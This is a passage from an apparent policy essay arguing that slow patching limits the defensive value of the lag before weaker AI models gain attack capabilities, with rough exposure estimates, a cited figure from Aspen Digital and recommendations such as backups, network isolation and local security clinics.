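The plan to use the lag for defence is weakest where organisations are slow to install fixes. Suppose 10,000 organisations use software with a serious flaw, and the number still exposed halves every 43 days as they install the fix. About 1,400 are still exposed after four months, and about 340 after seven. If the software's maker needs two of the four months to write the fix, about 3,800 are still exposed when the weaker models catch up.

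The actual situation is probably worse. Many of the organisations that haven't patched after four months can't, because they lack staff or depend on equipment the manufacturer no longer supports. Attackers also don't always wait for a cheaper model. Aspen Digital cites data showing that the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen to less than a day.

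Restrictions on new models don't solve this problem. A two-week delay is too short for a hospital that needs a year to replace an old scanner, and attackers can keep using model weights they already have throughout that year. A longer delay would help more, but only if the hospital could afford to replace the scanner in that time.

Patching also doesn't stop malware that doesn't need a flaw. Many password stealers work because someone opens a malicious file. Security software, a second step at login and offline backups protect against such malware whichever model helped to write it. A hospital can also put the old scanner on a separate network while it waits for a new one. These measures are well known and fairly cheap, but a small clinic or town council may have nobody to set them up. Aspen Digital supports a proposal to reach such places by bringing together university cybersecurity clinics,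 regional security centres and volunteer groups that already do this work locally.
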